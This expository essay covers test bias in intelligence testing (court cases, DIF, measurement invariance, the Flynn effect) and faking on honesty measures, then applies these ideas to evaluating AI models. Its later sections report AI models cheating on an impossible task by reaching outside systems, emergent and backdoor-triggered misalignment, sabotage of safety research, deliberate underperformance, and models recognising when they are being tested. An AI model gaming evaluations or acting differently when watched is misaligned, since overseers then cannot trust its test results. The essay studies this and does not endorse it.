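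Brigham should have hesitated when he found that Italians who had arrived twenty years earlier scored much higher than recent arrivals, but he concluded that the earlier immigrants had been superior. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this conclusion, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. The earlier arrivals more likely scored higher because they had had twenty years in America to learn English and become familiar with objects such as phonographs. Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator, complained in a 1924 review of Brigham's book that people were turning the tests into propaganda. His review appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*.

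Brigham retracted his conclusions in 1930. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national or racial groups, and that his own study was "without foundation". By then the Immigration Act of 1924 had sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

Historians disagree about whether the tests influenced that law. In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, Gould claimed that congressional debates often invoked the army data, and that without the data and eugenicist propaganda Congress might never have considered such harsh quotas. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein replied in 1983 that Congress had taken virtually no notice of intelligence testing. Congress passed its first quotas by nationality in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, so the book can't have started the policy. But even if the debates didn't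 mention the army results, the results may still have influenced what politicians and voters believed. The tests gave restrictionists another argument, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

### Two rulings on the same tests

In the 1970s, schools in California and Chicago used IQ tests to help decide which children to put in special classes for the "educable mentally retarded" or "handicapped". These classes taught few academic subjects, and many children never left them. Black parents sued in both places. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal district court in California stopped the state from using the tests to place Black children in these classes. Nine months later, in *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), a federal district court in Illinois let Chicago keep using them, although the two cases involved largely the same tests and several of the same witnesses.

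| | California | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of all pupils | 10% | 62% |
| Black share of pupils in the special classes | 25% | 82% |
| Who had to prove the case | The state, that the tests were valid for Black children | The parents, that the tests were biased |
| What the judge relied on most | The lack of validation | The questions themselves |

The California judge, Robert Peckham, began with the gap in scores. On one Wechsler test, Black children aged six to ten averaged 88 and white children 103. Publishers had developed the tests on white children. In the 1970s they added Black children to the norm samples but hardly changed the questions, and Peckham thought this could not remove an existing bias. He also noted that publishers had adjusted the tests to even out differences between boys and girls, but had never tried this for race.

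Peckham also cited two studies of how well the scores predicted school grades. The correlation was 0.14 for Black children and 0.25 for white children in the first study, and 0.20 and 0.46 in the second. The first study is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because with 201 Black and 430 white children, a gap of 0.11 is only about 1.3 standard errors. A witness for the state testified that Black children's scores were less spread out, which lowers a correlation in the same way as range restriction.

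The Chicago judge, John Grady, was unimpressed by the experts on both sides and went through the tests question by question. He found eight suspect questions on the Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet. One of the nine asked the colour of rubies, and a child might hear "rubies" as the name Ruby. Another asked what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. He decided that nine questions among hundreds would almost never change where a child was placed.

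Grady also rejected the gap in average scores as proof of bias. Black children averaged lower on all 328 items of one test, so on the parents' theory every item had to be biased. He doubted that this could happen by accident. He thought poverty better explained the gap, because it deprived many children of early intellectual stimulation. The cases of the two girls named in the lawsuit did not support the parents' claim of bias, since the school system had mistaken their learning disabilities for retardation.

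Peckham's reasoning was sound as law, since a school that might put a child in a dead-end class for years ought to have evidence that its test works for that child. But a lack of evidence that a test is valid doesn't show that it is biased. Grady's method could reveal only bias he could recognize by reading. His argument about accidents also assumes that each item is biased or unbiased independently of the others. If Black children were less used to the examiners' English, for example, that alone could lower their scores on every item with spoken instructions.

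Both judges complained that nobody had systematically compared Black and white children's results on each item. Peckham did have one such comparison, in which Black six- and seven-year-olds missed the question about the smaller child more than twice as often as white children did. In 1986 he extended his ban to nearly all Black children referred for special education. According to Education Week (1992), he lifted the extension six years later, after a group of Black parents sued over it.

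### Tests without words

Psychologists had already tried to avoid cultural bias by removing words and facts from their tests. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a British test from 1938, the test-taker picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Raymond Cattell published a "culture-free" test of similar puzzles in 1940, but later gave it the more modest name "culture fair". Even a test of shapes favours people who are used to diagrams, time limits and solving abstract problems for strangers.

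A smaller gap on such tests would also be hard to interpret. In a study of 2,000 Black and 2,000 white children that Peckham cited, the gap was about 12 points in vocabulary but only 2 in coding, a task that involves replacing numbers with symbols. The vocabulary test might be more biased, but coding also requires less reasoning, so it might show a smaller gap even if neither test was biased.

The psychologist Robert Williams, a witness in both cases, had written a vocabulary test of Black slang on which white people generally did badly. Grady answered that one unfair test doesn't make other tests unfair. He was right, but Williams's test shows that the choice of items can determine whether Black or white people score higher, as it could for boys and girls on the Stanford-Binet. A gap in average scores therefore isn't enough to establish whether a test is biased.

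Anne Anastasi, an authority on testing, argued in 1961 that a culture-free test would not resolve the problem of cultural bias. If environment influences how people behave, she reasoned, it will also influence how they behave on a test (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). Suppose children in one district have worse schools and reason less well as a result. An accurate test of reasoning should show a gap between them and other children, and a test that shows no gap misses a real difference.

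### Four meanings of bias

Peckham, Grady and the psychologists who testified before them often meant different things by bias. Let X be a person's test score, Y their later performance, such as grades, and θ their level on whatever the test is supposed to measure. For two groups, A and B, a test or its user might have to meet any of four separate conditions.

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Do the groups score equally on average? | mean of X in A = mean of X in B |
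| Do scores predict equally? | mean of Y at a given X in A = mean of Y at the same X in B |
| Do the items work in the same way? | P(pass) at a given θ in A = P(pass) at the same θ in B |
| Is the selection rule fair? | Disputed; one version is P(selected, if able to succeed) in A = the same in B |

Checking whether groups have equal average scores is the least useful test of bias, because an unbiased measure can still produce different averages. For example, men are taller than women on average when measured with an accurate tape measure.

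Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the condition of equal prediction in the 1960s. She defined a test as biased against a group if predictions from a single line fitted to everyone are consistently too low for that group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies found that Black students' grades were lower than their SAT scores predicted.

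### Equal prediction and unequal selection

Even if scores predict equally well for both groups, a college that uses them may reject a larger share of the good candidates from one group. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the college admits everyone with a high score. In both groups, 70 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers would graduate if admitted.

| | Group A | Group B |
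|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all admitted | 60 | 30 |
| Low scorers, all rejected | 40 | 70 |
| High scorers who would graduate | 42 | 21 |
| Low scorers who would graduate | 12 | 21 |
| Share of able candidates admitted | 42/54 = 78% | 21/42 = 50% |
| Places per able candidate | 60/54 = 1.11 | 30/42 = 0.71 |

The test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, because people with the same score have the same chance of graduating in either group. But an able candidate from group A has a 78 per cent chance of getting in, compared with only 50 per cent for an equally able candidate from group B. The test is imperfect, so it misses some able people in both groups, and a larger share of group B's able people score low.

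Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that each group should get places in proportion to the number of its members who could succeed. His rule would require the college to admit another 17 people from group B, all low scorers. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that equally successful candidates should have the same chance of selection, which would require 39 more. These low scorers from group B would have a 30 per cent chance of graduating, the same as the low scorers from group A whom the college rejects. The college cannot give equal treatment both to people with equal scores and to people with equal ability, and Thorndike wrote that these two kinds of fairness "will always be in conflict".

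In 1971, Richard Darlington showed how much the definitions of a culturally fair test differ by expressing them as correlations. If performance correlates at 0.2 with membership in group A and at 0.5 with test score, each definition implies a different correlation between group membership and test score.

| Definition of fairness | Group's correlation with test score |
|---|---|
| Group adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known (Cleary) | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 |
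| Group differs as much on the test as in performance (Thorndike) | 0.20 |
| Group is unrelated to score among people who perform equally well | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Groups score equally | 0 |

Cleary's value follows from the same multiplication rule as Spearman's loadings. If group is related to performance only through the test score, then the correlation between group and performance (0.2) must equal the correlation between group and score times the correlation between score and performance (0.5). The correlation between group and score must therefore be 0.4. Oddly, the worse a test predicts performance, the larger the gap in scores Cleary's definition requires. If the test correlated with performance at only 0.2, the correlation between group and score would have to be 1. The first three definitions agree if the test predicts performance perfectly, and all four agree if the groups perform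 equally well.

Psychologists largely stopped proposing definitions of test fairness after 1976. By then several had concluded that the choice between definitions depends on values, so statistics alone can't settle it. The US Employment Service made a choice in 1981, when it began to rank job applicants only against members of their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### Comparing people of equal ability

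The third of the four conditions in the table, that items work the same way for both groups, is called measurement invariance. It concerns the test itself rather than how a college uses it. Invariance allows the groups to have different averages, but people of the same ability must have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF).

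Testers can't observe θ, so they usually match people by total test score. The most common check uses a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical research. The tester sorts people into bands by total score and counts how many from each group passed the item in each band. Here are invented results for one item and 300 pupils, with 100 in each band.

| Total score | A pass | A fail | B pass | B fail | A pass × B fail / 100 | A fail × B pass / 100 |
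|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 7.68 | 2.88 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| High | 48 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 7.68 | 2.88 |
| Sum | | | | | 24.36 | 9.76 |

Dividing the two sums gives 24.36 / 9.76 = 2.5. The odds of passing are about two and a half times as high for a pupil in group A as for a pupil in group B with a similar total score. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and the Educational Testing Service classes DIF as large when the ratio is above about 1.9 and the sample is big enough to rule out chance.

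Matching makes a difference because group A has more high scorers. If 30, 50 and 70 per cent of pupils in the three bands had passed in each group, the ratio would be 1, but group A would still have the higher overall pass rate, by 53 per cent to 47. Peckham's figure for the question about the smaller child was also an overall comparison, so it could not show how much of the difference was due to the question itself.

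The ratio can miss an item that favours group A among low scorers and group B among high scorers, because the two effects cancel out. A large ratio also doesn't show why an item is harder for one group. A question about interest rates may be harder because of an unfamiliar word, or because fewer of the group's members have studied percentages. If the test is supposed to measure knowledge of percentages, the second reason doesn't make the item defective. Test publishers therefore try to find the cause before they drop an item.

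### Bias shared by every item

Matching on total scores has a more serious weakness, which is that it can't detect a bias that affects all the items equally. Suppose every item is harder for group B by 0.5 on the scale of the one-parameter model, perhaps because the whole test is in B's second language. The chance that a pupil from group B passes an item of difficulty *b* is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^((b + 0.5) − θ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − (θ − 0.5)))

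The two expressions are equal, so this pupil will answer every item just like a pupil from group A whose level is 0.5 lower. The two pupils will tend to get the same total score, so the tester will match them. Within each band the two groups will pass every item equally often, so the tester will find no DIF. The whole bias will look like a real difference in ability. If the tester added one fair item, it would seem biased in favour of group B.

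Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds the items that are more biased than the rest of the test. To detect a bias shared by all the items, the tester needs evidence from outside the test, such as the same pupils' scores when tested in their first language. A DIF analysis comparing different developers' AI models would likewise miss the bias if every question in an alignment test suited the way one company trains its models.

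### Rising scores

People born at different times can also respond differently to a test. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed in the 1980s that IQ scores had been rising in many countries, a trend now called the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* puts the average gain at about two to four points a decade since the early twentieth century. Gains have been about twice as large on tests of fluid ability, such as completing patterns, as on tests of acquired knowledge, which counts against the idea that abstract puzzles are free of culture.

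Publishers reset the average score to 100 whenever they draw up new norms, which hides the rise. At three points a decade, someone who scores 73 on a test with twenty-year-old norms would score about 67 on a new one, below a cutoff of 70. Over eighty years the gain adds up to 24 points, so the average person of eighty years ago would have had an IQ of 76 by today's norms. That is hard to reconcile with how competently people of that time ran their lives.

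Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. He thought they had grown used to classifying things abstractly, which earns points on the tests. A person in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Saying that both are mammals earns the points.

Measurement invariance offers a way to test this idea. Suppose the average score on each part of a test is

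average score = *c* + *a* × average θ

where *a* is the loading of that part and *c* is a constant. If the test works in the same way for both generations, *a* and *c* stay the same, and a gain in θ should raise each part in proportion to its loading. A gain of 5 points in θ would add 4 points to a part with a loading of 0.8 and 2 points to one with a loading of 0.4. If the second part rose by 7 points instead, the other 5 must have come from something else, such as practice with that kind of puzzle.

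Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this kind of analysis to five sets of data, including scores on a Dutch version of Wechsler's adult test from 1967 and 1999. They concluded that invariance between the generations was "untenable". Some parts of the tests had become easier or harder for people of the same ability, so the rise in scores can't be read simply as a rise in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* later found the same problem in a series-completion test, where researchers could predict which items had the largest gains.

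The gains have since slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries, though *To g or Not to g?* notes that some researchers attribute the apparent reversals to methodological problems. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, reported a decline that did pass the test of invariance, so the later students seem to have been worse at what the test measures. Testing for invariance can show that a difference is in the ability rather than in the test, but it can't show what caused the difference.

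A developer who compares alignment scores across years needs the same kind of check. If newer models have simply become familiar with one type of question, their scores will rise much more on those questions than on the rest.

### Why equal measurement gives unequal prediction

If two groups differ in average ability, a test with any measurement error can usually either measure them equally well (invariance) or predict equally well for them (Cleary's condition), but not both. The psychologist Roger Millsap showed this in the 1990s.

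Suppose true scores average 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and the test is invariant, with a reliability of 0.80 in each group. Later performance depends only on the true score. Scores regress towards the average of a person's own group, so for someone who scores 100 the best estimate of the true score is

Group A: 100 + 0.8 × (100 − 100) = 100

Group B: 90 + 0.8 × (100 − 90) = 98

People from group B who score 100 will therefore do slightly worse later than people from group A with the same score. A single prediction line for everyone would overpredict group B's later performance, and by Cleary's definition the test would be biased in their favour, even though it measures both groups in the same way.

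More troubling, a biased test can look unbiased to an investigator who checks only its predictions. In this example, the two prediction lines would coincide only if the test scored everyone in group B 2.5 points too low. A member of group B who scores 100 would then have an estimated true score of 90 + 0.8 × (102.5 − 90), or 100, the same as for a member of group A with that score.

Selection has a similar problem. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that when an invariant test is used with a single cutoff, it generally accepts a larger share of the suitable candidates from the higher-scoring group, as in the college example. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected and generalized the result. An employer could therefore use a test with no biased items, apply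 the same cutoff to everyone, and still reject a larger share of the good candidates from one group.

### Jensen and his critics

Arthur Jensen made the fullest case for the tests in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980). He argued that the main tests predicted school and job performance about as well for Black as for white Americans who had grown up speaking English. Where the predictions differed in accuracy, they were usually too high for Black people. He also pointed out that the items hardest for one group were generally the hardest for the other. He reasoned that if Black children were missing questions because of unfamiliar content, the order of difficulty should have differed between the groups.

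Critics replied that the criterion may be biased too. If a teacher marks Black pupils down, a test that underestimates them will predict their grades accurately. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that this could explain why the SAT overpredicts Black students' grades, since the SAT may be biased but less so than the grades. Borsboom and colleagues instead argue that even an invariant test would produce some overprediction. Jensen's evidence about the order of difficulty can't rule out a bias shared by all the items either. In the example where every item was 0.5 harder for group B, the order would be the same in both groups.

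Jensen's evidence counts against the claim that the scores don't predict how Black pupils will do at school. It doesn't show that the tests measure ability equally well in both groups, because Millsap's result means equal prediction can be a sign of unequal measurement. None of these checks can show why the groups' averages differ. Jensen believed the cause was partly genetic, but Grady, who ruled for the tests, noted that Black people who moved to the northern states often gained in IQ, and that Black children adopted by white families tended to score much like those families' own children.

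Peckham thought prediction was the wrong standard for schools in any case. An employer may turn away someone who is likely to do the job badly, but a school exists to teach children who are likely to do badly without help. The special classes also taught so little that children who entered them were bound to fall further behind, so their later marks would have matched their low scores even if those scores were wrong.

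## Measuring honesty and other dispositions when the test-taker can fake

The checks for bias rely on the assumption that people are trying to do well on the test. This is usually true of intelligence tests, and trying can't raise anyone's score above their real ability. A boy who can repeat only five digits can't repeat nine just because he wants to. But if the examiner asks him whether he ever lies, he can give whichever answer he thinks will please the examiner.

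### Best effort and ordinary conduct

Lee Cronbach's textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949) distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. A test of maximum performance, such as a vocabulary test, shows what people can do when they try. A tester who wants to know what people usually do needs a test of typical performance, such as a questionnaire about honesty or diligence.

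People's best performance can differ from their usual performance, even on the same task. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli (1988) compared how fast supermarket cashiers worked on ordinary shifts, when the tills recorded their speed, with how fast they worked when asked to do their best on a standard set of groceries. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so a manager who hired the fastest cashiers in the trial would often have missed those who were fastest on ordinary shifts.

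People can't pass a test of maximum performance without the ability it measures, unless they guess well or have seen the questions, but they can pass an honesty test by working out what the tester wants and supplying it. Failing an honesty test is therefore more informative than passing one. A child who takes money from a desk will steal in at least some circumstances, while a child who leaves it there may be honest or just careful.

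Alignment is partly an ability, since a model can misunderstand an instruction it is disposed to follow. But it is mainly a disposition, and a model that can work out what its testers want can pass an alignment test in the same way as the boy.

### Concealed chances to cheat

One way to avoid faking is to observe people who don't know they are being tested. In 1924 the Institute for Social and Religious Research appointed Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, to study whether moral education worked. They tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each, according to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the project. They published the results in 1928 as *Studies in Deceit*.

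Hartshorne and May drew up ten requirements for a good test. The situation had to be natural, give every child the same opportunity to deceive, and arouse no suspicion. The test also had to keep working after the public had heard of it, and the examiner was not supposed to deceive the children. Hartshorne and May admitted that no technique met all ten requirements. Probably none could, since a test that arouses no suspicion nearly always involves the examiner deceiving the children.

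| Behaviour | Procedure | Sign of deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating with an answer key | Researchers secretly copied pupils' answers to a 120-word vocabulary test, then had pupils mark their own papers | The paper no longer matched the copy |
| Peeping | Pupils tried to complete a block puzzle with their eyes shut | Three successes in a row, which had a 1 in 4,096 chance without peeping |
| Stealing | Each pupil got a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to another puzzle | The box came back without the dime |
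| Lying | Researchers asked pupils whether they had cheated | A cheat denied it |

The teacher left the room during the classroom tests, and Hartshorne and May's examiner left the pupils unsupervised while they marked their own papers. The full set of tests included twenty-two chances to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. Hartshorne and May also tried giving neighbours slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They abandoned this method because they could not reliably tell copying from ordinary mistakes.

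Deceit in one kind of situation only weakly predicted deceit in another. The average correlation was about 0.23, although it was higher when the situations were very similar. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a unified trait. According to their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depended mostly on the situation, on what the child had learned in similar ones, and on whether the child understood what the act implied.

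Hartshorne and May also looked at whether children who knew what was right behaved better. Their *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* had described tests of moral knowledge. According to Fairchild, they found no specific relation between an individual child's knowledge and conduct, though groups with higher standards tended to behave better. Children seemed to know that different answers were expected in Sunday school and in the street.

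Some of Hartshorne and May's other findings are less secure. They reported a high correlation between intelligence and honesty, but a child who knows all the words on a vocabulary test has no reason to change any answers, and a clever child may suspect that the examiner kept a copy of the original answers. They also reported more classroom cheating among children whose parents came from southern Europe. A child who is still learning English has more to gain from an answer key, so the same test may not have tempted everyone equally. However, they were careful to claim only that they had measured deception in the kinds of situation they had studied.

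### What happens when testers add up the results

Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He dropped the least reliable tests and found a general component that accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variance in the rest. He concluded that children bring some general tendency towards honesty to each situation, but agreed with them that nobody is simply honest or dishonest.

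Burton's figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is compatible with low correlations between situations. If six tests all correlate at 0.25, their largest component accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.25) / 6, or 37.5 per cent, of the variance. Even if the six tests were unrelated, it would account for 17 per cent.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein (1979) made a stronger case in *The Stability of Behavior*. He argued that a single act, like a single item on an intelligence test or one of Wissler's reaction times, is too unreliable to correlate highly with anything. In his studies, people's behaviour looked inconsistent from one occasion to the next, but averages over many occasions were stable.

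The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this helps. If any two situations correlate at 0.23, a total over nine of them has a reliability of

9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73

So if researchers gave the same children nine more situations of the same sort, the two totals should correlate at about 0.73. Predicting what a child will do in one new situation is much harder. The correlation between a total over *k* situations and a single new one is

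*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.23, the results are as follows.

| Situations in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Even a perfect measure of a child's general honesty would correlate at only 0.48 with behaviour in a single new situation. It would correctly predict which of two children would behave more honestly in that situation about 66 per cent of the time.

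Both sides can therefore claim support from the same data. A teacher who wants to know which pupils will cheat most over a year should add up many observations. The total is much less useful to a bank manager choosing someone to hold the key to the safe, because she is worried about one act. AI developers have both problems. An aggregate score may be a good guide to how often a model will mislead users in ordinary work, but a poor guide to what it will do in the single case with the highest stakes.

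Aggregation also treats situations as interchangeable, which Walter Mischel disputed. He argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that personality measures seldom correlate with behaviour above 0.30. In a study of college students' conscientiousness, Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) averaged each type of behaviour over repeated occasions. Students were fairly consistent within each type, such as handing in work on time, but different types still correlated at only 0.13 on average. Averaging over occasions reduces random error, but a student who is always punctual may still be untidy. Mischel thought that people were stable in their pattern of behaviour across situations, such as cheating on tests but never taking money, and a total score hides that pattern.

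Psychologists now mostly accept that people have general tendencies and that their behavior also depends heavily on the situation. Researchers still disagree about how consistent people's honesty is across situations, partly because the answer depends on which situations they sample.

### Faking on questionnaires

Planting dimes is slow and ethically awkward, so most testers use questionnaires, which are easy to fake. In one experiment, 30 social scientists and 50 undergraduates answered a widely used honesty test candidly, then retook it two weeks later as though a desirable job depended on it. Both groups changed a substantial number of answers.

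People also shade their answers when no job is at stake, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Many psychologists describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone who wants to look good will claim to be conscientious, agreeable and calm (low in neuroticism), so scores on these traits will correlate even if the traits are unrelated. The correlation can then look like a further trait. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes a 2002 paper by Colin DeYoung, Jordan Peterson and Daniel Higgins that interpreted such correlations as a higher-order trait, "stability". Four years later, DeYoung compared several methods of measurement and found strong evidence that a general bias towards favourable answers, a halo effect in self-ratings, contributed to the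 correlations.

Test builders have tried to catch fakers with validity scales. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory has fifteen items about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasional anger. A person who denies most of them is probably presenting too good a picture of themselves, but may be unusually virtuous, and the scale can't distinguish the two. Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Angelika Reiss (1996) found that adjusting personality scores for social desirability did not improve predictions of job performance.

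A behavioural measure can avoid the problem by making it impossible to catch anyone. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. They paid more for higher numbers up to five, and nothing for a six. About 35 per cent of participants reported a five, when honest reports would have produced 17 per cent. If every liar claimed a five, the share of liars, *L*, satisfies

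*L* + (1 − *L*) / 6 = 0.35

which gives 22 per cent. Nobody had to fear detection, so the result probably shows how people behave when they feel safe. But the method gives only a figure for the group and can't identify a single liar.

### Low effort and coaching

People can easily score below their true ability on purpose, though they can't fake an ability they lack. Binet worried that parents would coach children to seem deficient, and a prisoner who would be spared execution for a low enough IQ has a motive to do badly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a British government report, is therefore mistaken in suggesting that people do not typically underperform on purpose.

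Psychologists can catch some crude attempts to fake memory loss. They show someone fifty pictures, then fifty pairs of one old and one new picture, and ask which picture in each pair is familiar. A person who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 16 or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who scores 12 very probably recognized the right pictures and avoided them. The test doesn't catch a person who fakes fewer errors and scores 27.

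Lack of effort is more common than deliberate failure, but psychologists disagree about how much it matters. In *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (2011), Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined experiments that offered some participants a reward for doing well on an IQ test. Across 46 samples with 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly ten points, and by more among people with below-average IQs. If low scorers often aren't trying, some of the predictive power of IQ scores may come from motivation.

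Critics later pointed out that some of the largest effects came from work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges over fabricated drug research. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) ran three experiments with 1,201 adults and found an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 points. People who reported trying harder scored higher, but doing well on the test may partly explain why they reported more effort. Ten points is probably too high an estimate for most people, though Bates and Gignac tested healthy adult volunteers, so their result does not rule out larger effects among bored or hostile children.

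Coaching, like faking, can raise a score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier (2007) combined 64 studies in which nearly 27,000 people took the same tests more than once. Gains were largest on the tests with the lowest loadings on the general factor, and the correlation between gains and loadings was −1.00 after several corrections. Like Spearman's 1.02, this figure depends heavily on the corrections, but the direction is plausible because people learn the tricks of a particular puzzle without getting better at reasoning about anything else.

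### What AI models report about themselves

Researchers have given AI models many of the same questionnaires, and the answers can be consistent enough to look like a personality. But a language model has learned from many people's descriptions of themselves, and developers then train it to give answers that people like. It could therefore describe itself consistently and agreeably whether or not it behaves that way.

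Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models also give socially desirable answers. When they asked more items from a Big Five questionnaire at once, which made its purpose easier to recognize, the models' scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's scores shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the top 12 per cent.

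In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models' self-reports did not reliably predict how they behaved in tasks. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers far more consistently than its behaviour.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues found larger effects in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025). They told five models to answer as someone with a given personality, such as "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely lazy", and then gave them standard benchmarks. Instructions to act with low conscientiousness reduced scores on tests of truthfulness and ethics. They also reduced GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but some other models kept roughly the same knowledge scores and changed only on the safety tests.

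These results conflict less than they seem to. The benchmarks in the second study are mostly multiple-choice, so a model playing a careless character can simply pick wrong answers, which is closer to low effort on an IQ test than to misconduct. Fitz and colleagues also count lower scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons, among the drops in "safety-relevant metrics", although a model that knows less about weapons would ordinarily be safer. Their suggestion that more capable models are better actors is more worrying for testers, because a better actor can also fake honesty more convincingly.

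The ethics benchmark has the same weakness as Hartshorne and May's tests of moral knowledge. A model that picks the right answer can identify what people consider right, which is useful, but it could still behave badly.

Testers can watch behavior instead, sometimes by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The task resembled Hartshorne and May's puzzle, which pupils could hardly ever complete without cheating by opening their eyes. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

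### Whether misbehaviour is one trait

The dispute over *g* has lasted partly because nobody can easily train one human ability in isolation and see which others change. With an AI model, researchers can train one behaviour and see which others change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by recommending that AI should rule over people. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

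Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour, which seems to have spread because the training examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Soligo and colleagues then found a pattern of internal activity in one misaligned model, and when they removed it from models trained on different bad advice, those models also gave far fewer misaligned answers. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features resembling a "toxic persona", and restored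 good behaviour with a few hundred good examples. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it was also more likely to sabotage safety research.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained to give bad medical advice also misbehaves on other subjects. The model learned to give bad medical advice alone only when the researchers penalised changes to its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, it learned to misbehave generally, which was the simpler and more stable solution.

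When the researchers trained a model to give bad medical advice, its views on AI rule changed too. This is better evidence for a common cause than correlations are, because changing one behaviour would not have affected the others if each kind of misconduct were a separate habit.

But some of the same experiments suggest more than one trait. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with one that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied far more often but rarely volunteered the hostile opinions that the insecure-code model did. Complying with harmful requests and acting badly towards a well-meaning user seem to be different dispositions, and a single score would not distinguish them.

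Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and its wider misbehaviour appeared only with that phrase too. Such a model behaves consistently across subjects, but its behaviour depends entirely on one feature of the situation. Aggregating answers helps only if the sample includes the situations that matter, and testers who never used the phrase could combine thousands of good answers without learning about the bad ones.

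Researchers also produced these models by training them on data chosen to be bad, and the effects of such a strong intervention differ from the ordinary variation among models. Models from different companies may differ in honesty for one reason and in obedience for another, and the experiments can't show how strongly those differences are correlated.

### When a model recognizes the test

Hartshorne and May needed tests that aroused no suspicion. Such tests are becoming very hard to create for AI models. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Britain's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated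 in 96 per cent of the episodes of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

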